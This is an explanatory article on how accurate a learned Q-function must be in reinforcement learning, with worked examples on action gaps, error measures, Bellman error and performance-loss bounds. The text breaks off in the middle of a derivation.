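# How accurate a learned Q-function must be: choosing actions, estimating policy gradients and bootstrapping

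## What a Q-function is and what a learned one is used for

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards to make a sequence of decisions. A central object in the field is the Q-function, or action-value function, which gives the total long-run reward to expect after taking a given action in a given situation. Except in small problems, nobody can write this function down exactly, so programs learn an approximation from experience. How accurate the approximation must be depends on what the program uses it for.

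### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, such as a board position or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and the decision-maker, called the agent, takes an action a. The environment then returns a numerical reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The word "Markov" refers to this last condition, which means that a state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

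A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The aim is a policy with a large expected discounted reward,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, is the weight on a reward that comes one step later. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still has about 37% of its weight. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. This quantity, the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that count.

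The state value V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s when the agent follows π. The Q-function of π fixes the first action as well:

Q^π(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | first state s, first action a, then follow π].

*Error whitening* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods, accordingly describes Q^π as the objective J with the starting state and action given. The action a need not be one that π would ever take, so Q^π puts a price on departing from the policy for a single step. Averaging over the policy's own choices recovers the state value, V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q^π(s,a), with the sum running over the actions. The difference

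A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. Under the policy's own probabilities the advantages in any state average to zero.

Q* is the Q-function of the best policy, so Q*(s,a) is the highest expected return that any policy can obtain after taking action a in state s. An agent that has Q* can act optimally by following the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value in each state. It doesn't need to know how the environment works, whereas with only V* it would have to predict where each action leads. Watkins and Dayan (1992) note in *Q-Learning* that Q-values are useful because an agent that has learned them can easily decide what to do.

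### The Bellman equations

The discounted sum has a simple recursive structure. Everything after the first reward is again a discounted sum, beginning one step later and multiplied by γ. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation for a policy,

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V^π(s′)],

where the expectation runs over the possible next states. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. For the best policy, the value of the next state is the value of the best action there, and this gives the Bellman optimality equation:

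Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′)].

There is one such equation for every state-action pair, and Q* is the only function that satisfies them all. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that a quantity first defined as a sum of infinitely many rewards can thus be described by a condition on single steps. Learning algorithms use this condition because an agent can observe single steps.

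### One state, two actions

The smallest interesting case has one state. Action "good" pays 1, action "bad" pays 0, both lead back to the same state, and γ = 0.99. The best policy always picks good, so V* = 1 + 0.99 V*. Hence 0.01 V* = 1 and V* = 100, and the two optimal action values are

Q*(good) = 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100

Q*(bad) = 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.

A policy that always picks good earns 100 and a policy that always picks bad earns 0, yet Q*(good) and Q*(bad) differ by only 1%. This is because Q*(bad) is the value of picking bad once and acting optimally from then on, and a single bad choice loses only one point.

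Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate the same feature with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 and an even chance of falling permanently into a bad state, while abstaining gives no reward. The paper sets the value of the bad state so that abstaining is better by a tiny amount ε. The Q* value of eating is then −ε, which is the value of eating once and abstaining afterwards, something no fixed policy does. An agent that eats whenever it can gets −ε/(1−γ/2), which is nearly twice as bad when γ is close to 1. In the one-state example the corresponding factor is a hundred, because the agent can repeat its mistake forever.

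The action gap is the difference in true value between the best and second-best actions, here 1. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) objects to using it as a measure of difficulty because it measures the loss from leaving the optimal action "just once", rather than the difference in value between two policies. The gap also depends on the length of a time step. If each step of the example were split into ten shorter ones, with good giving a reward of 0.1 each time and the discount adjusted to match (about 0.999 per short step), V* would stay near 100, at 99.5, but the gap would fall to 0.1, about a thousandth of V*. In general, according to *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the difference between Q^π and V^π shrinks in proportion to the step length, so the values of all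 actions in a state approach the value of the state.

Now let the agent pick each action half the time. It earns 0.5 per step on average, so V^π = 0.5/0.01 = 50, and

Q^π(good) = 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5

Q^π(bad) = 0 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.5.

| Policy after the first action | V | Q(good) | Q(bad) | Advantage of good | Advantage of bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always good (the best policy, so Q is Q*) | 100 | 100 | 99 | 0 | −1 |
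| Each action half the time | 50 | 50.5 | 49.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always bad | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The gap between the two actions is 1 in every row, since both lead to the same place. The part of the value that the actions share varies from 0 to 99 across the rows, but it doesn't affect which action is better.

### Why Q-functions are approximate

With one state and two actions, a Q-function is a table with two entries, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. Murphy notes that the computation needed for an exact solution often grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, and the number of states multiplies with each variable used to describe a state. An exact solution is also hard to find because the agent usually does not know the transition probabilities and has only a finite sample of outcomes from the actions it tried.

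The usual solution is a function Q̂ that gives a value for any state and action and has far fewer adjustable parameters w than there are states. Modern methods use deep neural networks for this to handle large state spaces, according to the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026). Adjusting w to correct the value in one state also changes the values in others, which lets the agent generalise to states it has never visited but is also a source of error.

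An approximation can be much coarser than the effect of a single action. Bellemare and colleagues ran a test on a simulated bicycle, storing values on a grid with ten points along each of six variables and interpolating between them. Each grid cell spanned π/5 in the angle to the goal, while a time step of a hundredth of a second typically changed that angle by less than π/1000. The agent therefore had to tell actions apart by effects hundreds of times smaller than a grid cell.

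### Q-learning, one update at a time

Q-learning aims at Q*. The agent keeps a current estimate Q̂ and, in state s, takes an action a, usually the greedy one but now and then a random one so that it goes on trying everything. It observes the reward r and the next state s′, and forms a target from the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, with Q̂ standing in for the unknown Q*:

y = r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′,a′).

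If s′ ends the task, the target is r alone. The difference δ = y − Q̂(s,a) is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, and the update moves the estimate a fraction η of the way to the target:

Q̂(s,a) ← Q̂(s,a) + ηδ.

The target contains the learner's own estimate of what comes next, a practice known as bootstrapping.

In the one-state example, let both estimates start at 0 and η = 0.5. When the agent first tries good, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, and Q̂(good) becomes 0.5. When it then tries bad, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and Q̂(bad) becomes 0.2475. When it tries good again, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 1.495, and Q̂(good) rises to 0.9975. The ranking is correct after one update, but the values are still far from 100 and 99. Each further update of good removes only 0.5% of the remaining error, because the target rises with the estimate, so Q̂(good) needs about 920 updates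 to come within 1 of its true value.

With several states, reward information also has to spread from one state to the next. Murphy works through a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 for leaving at the bottom, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. After the first episode, only the last square has a positive value for moving down, which is 1. The second episode gives the middle square a value of 0.9 and the third gives the top square 0.81, because a square's value can reflect the exit reward only after the value of the square below it does.

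Watkins and Dayan proved that this procedure converges to Q* with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed (their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite). The proof also requires a look-up table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, and they point out that convergence may fail with other representations. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the belief that convergence in tables carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall.

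With a network, the update changes the parameters in place of a table entry:

w ← w + ηδ ∇Q̂(s,a),

where ∇Q̂(s,a) is the direction in which the parameters raise the value of that pair, and the calculation treats the target as a constant. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, is a version of this. It draws past transitions at random from a memory and, in the form that they published in 2015, computes the targets with an older, frozen copy of the network so that they do not shift at every step.

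### Actor-critic training, one update at a time

Actor-critic methods keep an explicit policy, the actor, with parameters θ, and a learned value function, the critic. The critic approximates the value of the actor's current policy, V^π or Q^π, and not Q*. The method rests on the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which a small change of θ most improves J:

∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) × E[Q^π(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)].

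Here the expectation is over the states that the policy visits, with earlier visits counting for more, and the actions it takes there. Moving the policy's parameters along ∇log π(a|s) makes action a more likely in state s, and Q^π(s,a) weights that change. Subtracting a quantity that depends only on the state from this weight leaves the expectation unchanged, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and so the subtracted term averages to zero over the policy's actions. Subtracting V^π(s) turns the weight into the advantage.

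One update of the basic algorithm, advantage actor-critic, goes as follows. The agent draws an action from the policy and observes r and s′. The critic's estimates V̂ supply a TD error,

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s),

which is a one-sample estimate of the advantage. The critic then moves V̂(s) in the direction of δ, exactly as in Q-learning but without the maximum, and the actor changes θ by a small multiple of δ ∇log π(a|s). (Murphy's version also multiplies the actor's step by γ once for every time step since the episode began.)

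In the one-state example, suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of good through the logistic function, starting at θ = 0, where both actions have probability one half. The slope of log π is then +0.5 for good and −0.5 for bad. With an exact critic, V̂ = 50, the TD error is 1 + 49.5 − 50 = +0.5 after good and 0 + 49.5 − 50 = −0.5 after bad. The slope times the TD error is +0.25 in both cases, so the update makes good more likely whichever action the agent tries. Multiplying by 1/(1−γ) = 100 gives a gradient of 25, which agrees with differentiating J directly. If the slopes were weighted by the raw Q-values, 50.5 and 49.5, the two products would be +25.25 and −24.75. Their average is also 0.25, but the agent would need many samples to estimate it.

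As the actor improves, the critic's target changes. Once the policy picks the good action 60% of the time, V^π is 60, and a critic that still estimates 50 is out of date. Murphy therefore recommends letting the critic learn faster than the actor.

### Three uses, and how error enters each

The most direct use of Q̂ is to pick the greedy action. The relevant comparison is usually with Q*, and errors in Q̂ affect the choice only by changing how the actions are ranked. For example, a Q̂ of 99.4 for the good action and 99.6 for the bad one is within 0.6 of Q* everywhere, but its greedy policy picks the bad action and has a value of zero.

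When Q̂ weights a policy gradient, it estimates Q^π, the Q-function of the current policy. An error that is the same for every action in a state cancels in expectation, but errors that differ between actions can change the direction in which the policy moves.

A bootstrapped target uses Q̂ at the next state, so any error there, multiplied by γ, enters the training target for the current state and then the targets for the states that lead to it.

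Most systems use one learned function for more than one of these purposes. DQN picks actions with one network and builds targets with an older copy of it. In advantage actor-critic, the same TD error weights the actor's gradient and corrects the critic's own estimate.

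## Measuring the error of a learned Q-function

Checking whether Q̂ is accurate enough for one of these uses requires choosing, in order, which true function Q̂ should match, which states and actions to test, how to obtain the true values there, and which error measure to compute. A careless choice at any step can make a poor Q-function look accurate or a useful one look bad.

### Choosing the true function

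A learned Q-function is compared with Q* when it is used to choose greedy actions and with Q^π when it is used to estimate a policy gradient. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* measures error against Q* because it studies the performance loss of the greedy policy. An actor keeps changing during training, so the tester should freeze a copy of the actor together with its critic and compare that critic with the frozen actor's Q^π. For a bootstrapped target, the comparison depends on the update rule. It is with Q* if the target takes a maximum over next actions, and with Q^π if the target uses the policy's own next action.

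A policy's Q-function can be far from the optimal Q-function, Q*. In the one-state example, estimates of 50.5 and 49.5 are exact for a policy that picks each action half the time, but both are 49.5 below Q*.

### Choosing states and actions

The test should cover the state-action pairs where the system will use Q̂. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) runs episodes with the current policy from random starting states and checks the estimate at every state-action pair visited. This suits a critic but leaves out the actions the policy rejects. If Q̂ badly underestimates a good action, a near-greedy policy will rarely take it, so the error will not show up in the test.

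The remedy is to test several actions in each sampled state. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) draws four candidate actions from the policy and executes each distinct one in a copy of the environment. The tested actions should always include the greedy action under Q̂, because taking a maximum tends to select overestimated values.

States whose outcome is already settled make a test too easy. On a problem that a language model always solves, for example, a constant estimate of 1 would be perfect. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests value estimates for language models on states drawn uniformly from the model's attempts at each problem, but keeps only problems that the model solves between 10% and 80% of the time.

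### Obtaining reference values

In a small problem, the true values can be computed. With 10 states and 5 actions, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy is a set of 50 linear equations in 50 unknowns, which can be solved directly. To compute Q*, one starts from any table of values and repeatedly replaces every entry with the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99, 459 sweeps are enough to cut that error a hundredfold.

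Some large problems also have exact values to compare against. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) studies deterministic tasks in which the only reward is 1 on reaching a goal, so the optimal value of a state is γ raised to the length of the shortest path. In these tasks it is better to convert values back into steps before measuring error. At γ = 0.99, a goal 500 steps away has a value of 0.0066. An estimate of twice that is off by less than 0.01 in value but by 69 steps in distance.

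If both the simulator and the policy are deterministic, one continuation is enough to estimate a state-action pair's value. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022), Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues reset a robot simulator to each state-action pair and ran the policy for 1,000 steps. At their discount factor of 0.99, a reward after that point has a weight below 0.00005.

When the exact value of a state-action pair can't be computed, the tester can estimate it by averaging simulated returns. The tester puts the simulator in state s, takes action a, follows the policy to the end and adds up the discounted rewards, repeating this n times. The average is an unbiased estimate of the value, with standard error σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single return. If the only reward is 1 for final success and there is no discounting, the value is the probability of success p, and σ = √(p(1−p)).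 At p = 1/2, σ is 0.5, so the standard error is 0.5/√256 ≈ 0.03 with 256 runs and 0.5/√20 ≈ 0.11 with 20.

*VinePPO* (2024), which introduces a method for training language models, tests value estimates by sampling 256 continuations from each reasoning step and counting an estimate as correct if it lies within 0.05 of their average return. When the true success probability is 1/2, that margin is 1.6 standard errors, so even an exact critic's estimates would be counted as wrong about 12% of the time.

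Chen, Dong and colleagues use the average of 20 continuations as a reference and report how far averages of fewer continuations fall from it. On one set of mathematics problems, the mean gap was 0.22 for a single continuation, 0.13 for two and 0.11 for three. For a 0-or-1 reward, the expected gap of a single continuation is 2p(1−p), where p is the probability of a reward of 1. This would be 0.5 if every state had p = 1/2, so many of the states must have had p close to 0 or 1, and the typical standard error of the 20-continuation references must have been about 0.075.

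Noise in the reference adds σ²/n to the measured squared error in expectation. An estimate that is off by 0.05 at p = 1/2 has a measured root mean square error of 0.12 with 20 continuations and 0.06 with 256. The tester can estimate σ²/n from the spread of the continuations and subtract it. Signed errors need no correction, because the noise averages out over many states. To measure bias, one continuation in each of many states therefore works better than many continuations in a few.

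Running more continuations does not correct the error from following the wrong policy. *ProAct* (2026), a method for language-model agents, finishes its continuations with random actions because running the language model would be too slow. This quickly gives a precise estimate, but of the random policy's value. In the one-state example, it would assign a value of 50 to an agent that earns 100.

### Choosing an error measure

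Worst-case error is the largest absolute gap between Q̂ and the true Q-function over all states and actions. Average squared error is the mean of the squared gaps over some distribution of states and actions, and its square root has the same units as the value. Signed bias is the mean of the signed gaps. Error in the differences is the gap between Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,a′) and the true difference between two actions in the same state. Rank agreement depends only on whether Q̂ puts actions in the right order. The table applies all five to the one-state example, where Q* is 100 for the good action and 99 for the bad one.

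| Estimates (good, bad) | Worst-case error | Root mean square error | Signed bias | Error in the difference | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 59 | 40 | 40 | −40 | 0 | right |
| 99.4, 99.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.2 | wrong |
| 100, 90 | 9 | 6.4 | −4.5 | +9 | right |

The second row is the best of the three by worst-case error, root mean square error and bias, yet its greedy policy earns nothing while the other two earn the maximum. Worst-case error is the measure that supports guarantees, but it doesn't show how common errors of that size are, since a single unusual state can determine it. A finite test gives only a lower bound on it. The average squared error doesn't show where the errors are or whether the actions in a state share them. Errors of opposite sign cancel in the bias, as in the second row.

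The error in the differences between action values is close to what an action choice or a policy gradient depends on. It leaves out any error that all the actions share, which matters for bootstrapping. With the estimates in the first row, every target for a transition into this state is 39.6 too low. Rank agreement does not measure the size of the differences. The estimates in the last row put the actions in the right order but make the advantage of good over bad ten times too large, which would distort a policy gradient.

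Experiments also show large value errors alongside good policies. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) tests learners on 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 5 actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so no value can exceed 100. Q-learning overestimated values by 33, and double Q-learning, a variant meant to counter overestimation, underestimated them by 16. Both still produced policies that performed acceptably. In Farahmand's example, a random walk along a chain of 500 states, the worst-case error after k sweeps of the Bellman optimality equation shrank roughly as γ^k and the performance loss as γ^(1.85k). When the error had fallen to 5% of its starting size, the loss had fallen to about 0.4% of its own.

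Chen, Wang and colleagues report both the mean and the standard deviation of the bias across state-action pairs. They argue that the standard deviation is just as important, since a uniform bias leaves the choice of action unchanged. They divide both by the size of the policy's average return, because returns grow during training and an error of 10 matters less later on. On a simulated four-legged robot, their algorithm underestimated values slightly and almost uniformly, and it learned much faster than a standard algorithm whose bias had a large, fluctuating standard deviation. The standard deviation is an imperfect measure of the error in the differences between actions' values, because it also includes variation in the bias from state to state, which doesn't affect the choice of action, and any randomness in the returns.

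Rank correlation can mislead in a similar way. On a fixed set of states, *FOCUS* (2026), a method for training critics of language-model agents, compares the critic's values with references from tree search, using squared error and Spearman's rank correlation (the correlation between two orderings). A critic can score well on a correlation across states by telling easy situations from hard ones. Suppose that the two actions in one state are worth 0.9 and 0.85 and those in another 0.1 and 0.05, and that the critic swaps the values within each state. The rank correlation over all four is still 0.6, although the critic ranks the wrong action higher in both states. A test of action choice therefore has to compare actions within the same state.

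Measuring a Q-function's error also requires accurate reference values. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* uses the average of three continuations per action. With so few, two actions with success probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 get different averages 72% of the time, and a quarter of those pairs of averages are in the wrong order. Even a perfect critic would agree with the references on only 75% of such pairs, so the 57% agreement reported in the paper understates the critic's accuracy.

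### When the average misses where the policy goes

The average error of a learned Q-function depends on the distribution of state-action pairs it is averaged over. Suppose a warehouse robot's log contains 100,000 state-action pairs, 100 from a side corridor and the rest from the main hall. Q̂ is wrong by 0.1 in the hall and by 10 in the corridor. The mean squared error over the log is 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 0.11, so the root mean square error is 0.33. If a new policy spends half its time in the corridor, the mean squared error over the pairs it visits is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 100 ≈ 50, and the root mean square error is 7.1.

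The concentrability coefficient measures how bad this can get. For a policy π and a data distribution μ, it is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often π visits the pair and how often μ contains it:

C = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a),

where d^π is the share of time that π spends on each pair, with later steps discounted. Each pair's weight under the policy is at most C times its weight in the data, so the mean squared error along the policy's path is at most C times the mean squared error over the data. In the warehouse C = 0.5/0.001 = 500, and the limit on the root mean square error is √500 × 0.33 ≈ 7.4, only a little above the actual 7.1.

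A sampled test can be even more misleading. If the tester draws 1,000 pairs from the log, there is a 37% chance that none comes from the corridor, in which case the measured error is 0.1. If the error of 10 is an overestimate, it will lead a policy that maximises Q̂ into the corridor.

C is infinite if the policy visits a state-action pair that is missing from the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example where C is small, with one state, two actions and data from random choices. For the policy that always picks one action, C is 2, whereas the ratio between the probabilities of whole action sequences doubles at every step and reaches 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 steps. The paper also describes a finer coefficient, which compares only the errors that the chosen family of functions can produce. For functions linear in a set of features, the data then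 need to cover only the feature directions that the policy reaches, so this coefficient can be finite even when C is infinite. Farahmand's version takes the worst ratio at each future step, adds these ratios up with discounting, and uses the largest sum over all policies, because the greedy policy is unknown until Q̂ has been learned.

C can't be computed in a large problem because that requires knowing how often each state-action pair is visited. In practice, if the policy is safe to run, the test states can be drawn from its own episodes, which makes C equal to 1.

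### Bellman error and value error

Reference values require a simulator or the freedom to experiment. The Bellman error seems to avoid this, because it needs only the learned function and recorded transitions. For a fixed policy it is

ε(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − (r(s,a) + γ E[Q̂(s′,a′)]),

with a′ drawn from the policy. (This is minus the expected TD error, as the previous section defined it.) The value error is Δ(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Q^π(s,a). Substituting Q̂ = Q^π + Δ into the first formula and cancelling the terms that satisfy the Bellman equation leaves

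ε(s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γ E[Δ(s′,a′)], or Δ(s,a) = ε(s,a) + γ E[Δ(s′,a′)].

Let E be the largest absolute Bellman error and D the largest absolute value error. The second equation implies D ≤ E + γD, so

D ≤ E/(1−γ).

The same bound holds between Q̂ and Q* when the target contains a maximum, because the maxima of two lists cannot differ by more than the largest difference between their entries. The first equation gives the reverse bound, E ≤ (1+γ)D. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the resulting range is wide. At γ = 0.99, a worst-case Bellman error of 1 can accompany a worst-case value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. An estimate that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 1, because its target is also 99 too high.

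At γ = 0.99, a Bellman error of 100 can accompany a value error of 10,000. *Hybrid Reward-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Quantum Circuit Synthesis* (2025) overlooks this. It reports an average Bellman error typically below 100, under 1% of the maximum reward of 10,000, and takes this as confirmation that the Q-values are close to the true returns.

When the same data come from the policy itself, they can be used in a better way. Applying the equation for Δ repeatedly along the policy's path turns the value error into a discounted sum of future Bellman errors. Jiang and Xie state that the bias of the estimated return from the starting states equals the average signed Bellman error over d^π, divided by 1−γ. An average of −0.02 at γ = 0.99 means the estimate is 2 too low. Positive and negative TD errors that cancel do not bias this estimate, so the tester should average the errors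 before taking absolute values.

Squared TD errors from sampled transitions also overestimate the squared Bellman error, on average by the variance of the target, as Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023). If the good action in the one-state example gave a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, the exact Q-function would have a mean squared TD error of 1 and a Bellman error of zero. The variance depends on Q̂, so comparing two Q-functions by their squared TD errors can favour the one with the larger Bellman error. With a simulator, the tester can draw two independent next states for each state-action pair and multiply the two TD errors. Zitovsky and colleagues avoid the need for a simulator by training a second network to predict the target's average from s and a, then comparing Q̂ with this prediction on held-out data.

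### Low Bellman error with high value error

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the connection on five simulated robots with deterministic physics, so the noise just described played no part. The task was to learn Q^π for a fixed expert policy from a million transitions. Some datasets came from the expert and others from increasingly noisy versions of it. At noise level 0.5, half the actions were completely random and the rest had random disturbances. One training method, Bellman residual minimisation, directly reduced the squared Bellman error on the data. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fitted Q̂ to targets computed from a slowly changing copy of itself. The results for the humanoid robot follow, with value error as a fraction of the expert's average true value.

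| Data from | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

Between the expert's data and the noisiest data, residual minimisation's Bellman error fell by a factor of 16, while its value error rose tenfold. Fitted Q-evaluation had a larger Bellman error and a smaller value error than residual minimisation in every row. But on another robot, the half-cheetah, fitted Q-evaluation diverged in several runs at the two lowest noise levels, and the researchers left those runs out.

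These results are consistent with the bound, which covers all state-action pairs, because the experiment measured the Bellman error only on pairs like those in the data. The expert's average true value was at least 388 on every robot, so a value error of 0.63 times that average is at least 244 in units of reward. That is more than 900 times the measured root mean square Bellman error of 0.26, but the bound allows a factor of only 100. The absolute Bellman error along the paths that the expert takes from the tested pairs must therefore average at least 2.4, about nine times the measured error.

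A two-state example from the same paper shows how this happens. All rewards are zero, and the data contain the step from the first state to the second but nothing after that. If Q̂ is C in the first state and C/γ in the second, the Bellman error on the data is zero for any C, but the value error is C. The noisy robot data lack this next-step data everywhere, because the target uses the expert's action in the next state and the log contains a different action. Residual minimisation adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation, so it can make them equal at the wrong value. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps the target fixed while it fits, and does well as long as the network generalises to the missing actions.

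Even with complete data, the factor of 100 allows a large value error alongside a small Bellman error. After training on a single complete episode of the half-cheetah, residual minimisation had a mean Bellman error of 0.41 and a mean value error of 23.4, which is 57 times as large. A network trained directly on the observed returns had a mean Bellman error of 2.76 and a mean value error of 2.75. Its value errors varied from step to step, whereas those of residual minimisation had the same sign over long stretches and cancelled in the Bellman error.

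The Bellman error is more useful for comparing functions trained by the same method, if the test data come from the policy. Among 60 functions trained by residual minimisation for each robot, its correlation with value error was between 0.74 and 0.99 on the expert's data, but negative for all five robots on data with noise 0.1.

Zitovsky and colleagues think that many researchers abandoned the Bellman error too soon. They prove that a small mean squared Bellman error guarantees an accurate estimate of Q* if every state-action pair has probability at least ψ > 0 in the data. They attribute earlier failures to poor estimates of the error, poor coverage and sets of candidate Q-functions that were all bad. On Atari games, their corrected estimate identified the better Q-functions well.

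Their guarantee is loose, though. With data spread evenly over 50 state-action pairs and γ = 0.99, a root mean square Bellman error of 0.001 guarantees a value error of at most 0.7, but the bound on the performance loss is 1,000. That is ten times the largest possible value when rewards are at most 1. They also concede that the method has limited use for continuous actions, which Fujimoto and colleagues used in their experiments.

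## Checking that the greedy action is the right one

Because a greedy policy uses Q̂ only to rank actions, the error it can tolerate in a state depends on the action gap there.

### The half-gap rule

Take one state s and let ε be the largest error |Q̂(s,a) − Q*(s,a)| over the actions there. Let a* be the best action and g the action gap, so that every worse action a has Q*(s,a) ≤ Q*(s,a*) − g. If ε < g/2, then

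Q̂(s,a*) ≥ Q*(s,a*) − ε > Q*(s,a*) − g + ε ≥ Q*(s,a) + ε ≥ Q̂(s,a),

so the best action also has the highest estimate and the greedy choice is correct. In the one-state example, where the gap is 1, any errors below 0.5 are harmless.

Larger errors don't always cause a mistake, as with the estimates of 60 and 59. With two actions, the greedy choice is wrong only if the error in the difference between their estimates is at least as large as the gap. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the greedy choice in the one-state example is wrong 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it is wrong 0.2% of the time.

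When the greedy action â is not the best one, the cost of that single decision is still limited:

Q*(s,â) ≥ Q̂(s,â) − ε ≥ Q̂(s,a*) − ε ≥ Q*(s,a*) − 2ε.

One greedy decision, followed by optimal behaviour, therefore costs either nothing or an amount between g and 2ε.

Here ε bounds the error on every action in the state, including untried ones. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies how many trials it takes to find a good action among a very large number of them in a single decision. It assumes that some linear function of d known features matches the true values to within ε, and that the learner observes the exact value of any action it tries. With d = 200, trying about 1,350 well-chosen actions is enough to find one within about 42ε of the best, however many actions there are. For some sets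 of features, though, finding an action within close to ε of the best takes more than 30 billion trials. So even when a function class can fit Q* well, the learned function's error on untried actions may not be small.

### Adding up the mistakes

The performance difference lemma converts the cost of single decisions into the performance loss of a whole policy. For any two policies π and π′ and any starting state s₀,

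V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1/(1−γ) × E[A^π(s,a)],

where the average runs over the states and actions on the path of π′, with later steps discounted. Researchers usually credit the lemma to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

The proof sums the advantages A^π along the path of π′, weighting step t by γ^t. The advantage at step t is the expected value of r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t), so every V^π term after the first appears twice in the sum with opposite signs and cancels. This leaves the discounted rewards minus V^π(s₀), whose expected value is V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀).

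Now let π be the best policy and π′ the greedy policy π̂. The lemma becomes

V*(s₀) − V^π̂(s₀) = 1/(1−γ) × E[V*(s) − Q*(s,a)],

with the average over the path of π̂. The performance loss is thus the average cost of one decision multiplied by the effective horizon. Always picking the bad action in the one-state example costs 1 per decision, and 1 × 100 = 100 is the whole loss.

If ε is now the worst-case error over all states and actions, every decision costs at most 2ε, so

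performance loss ≤ 2ε/(1−γ).

Singh and Yee published this bound for Q-functions in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), extending a result for state values from a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas. Their proof takes the state where the loss is largest and shows that the loss there is at most 2ε plus γ times itself. For state values the bound is slightly smaller, 2γε/(1−γ), because an agent that knows the rewards and transition probabilities uses the estimates only for the next state. If the agent chooses actions whose Q̂ estimates are up to δ below the highest, each decision can increase the loss by another δ, which adds δ/(1−γ) to the bound.

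The one-state example comes very close to this bound. Let Q̂ be 99.49 for the good action and 99.51 for the bad one. Both errors are 0.51, about half a percent of the true values, and the bound is 2 × 0.51/0.01 = 102. The greedy policy always picks the bad action and loses 100, the largest loss possible in this example. With errors of 0.49, it would pick the good action and lose nothing.

For rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ). To guarantee a loss below 1% of that maximum, ε must be at most 0.005, whatever the discount factor. An error of 0.005 is 0.005% of the maximum at γ = 0.99 and 0.0005% at γ = 0.999.

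Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss, the left-hand side of the bound, need not mean that the policy nearly succeeds. In the previous section's example, where the goal is 500 steps away, a policy that never reaches it loses only 0.0066.

### A bound from the final Bellman error

The worst-case value error ε is rarely known, but computing the worst-case Bellman error β doesn't require Q*. Since ε ≤ β/(1−γ), as shown earlier, substituting this into the bound above gives 2β/(1−γ)². The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) do this for state values. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 20,000β.

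A more direct argument removes one factor of 1/(1−γ). The target in the Bellman optimality equation uses the highest Q̂ in the next state, which is also the estimate for the action that π̂ takes there. The same β therefore measures the error of Q̂ in two equations, the one for Q* and the one for Q^π̂. It follows that Q̂ lies within β/(1−γ) of both functions. For any state s,

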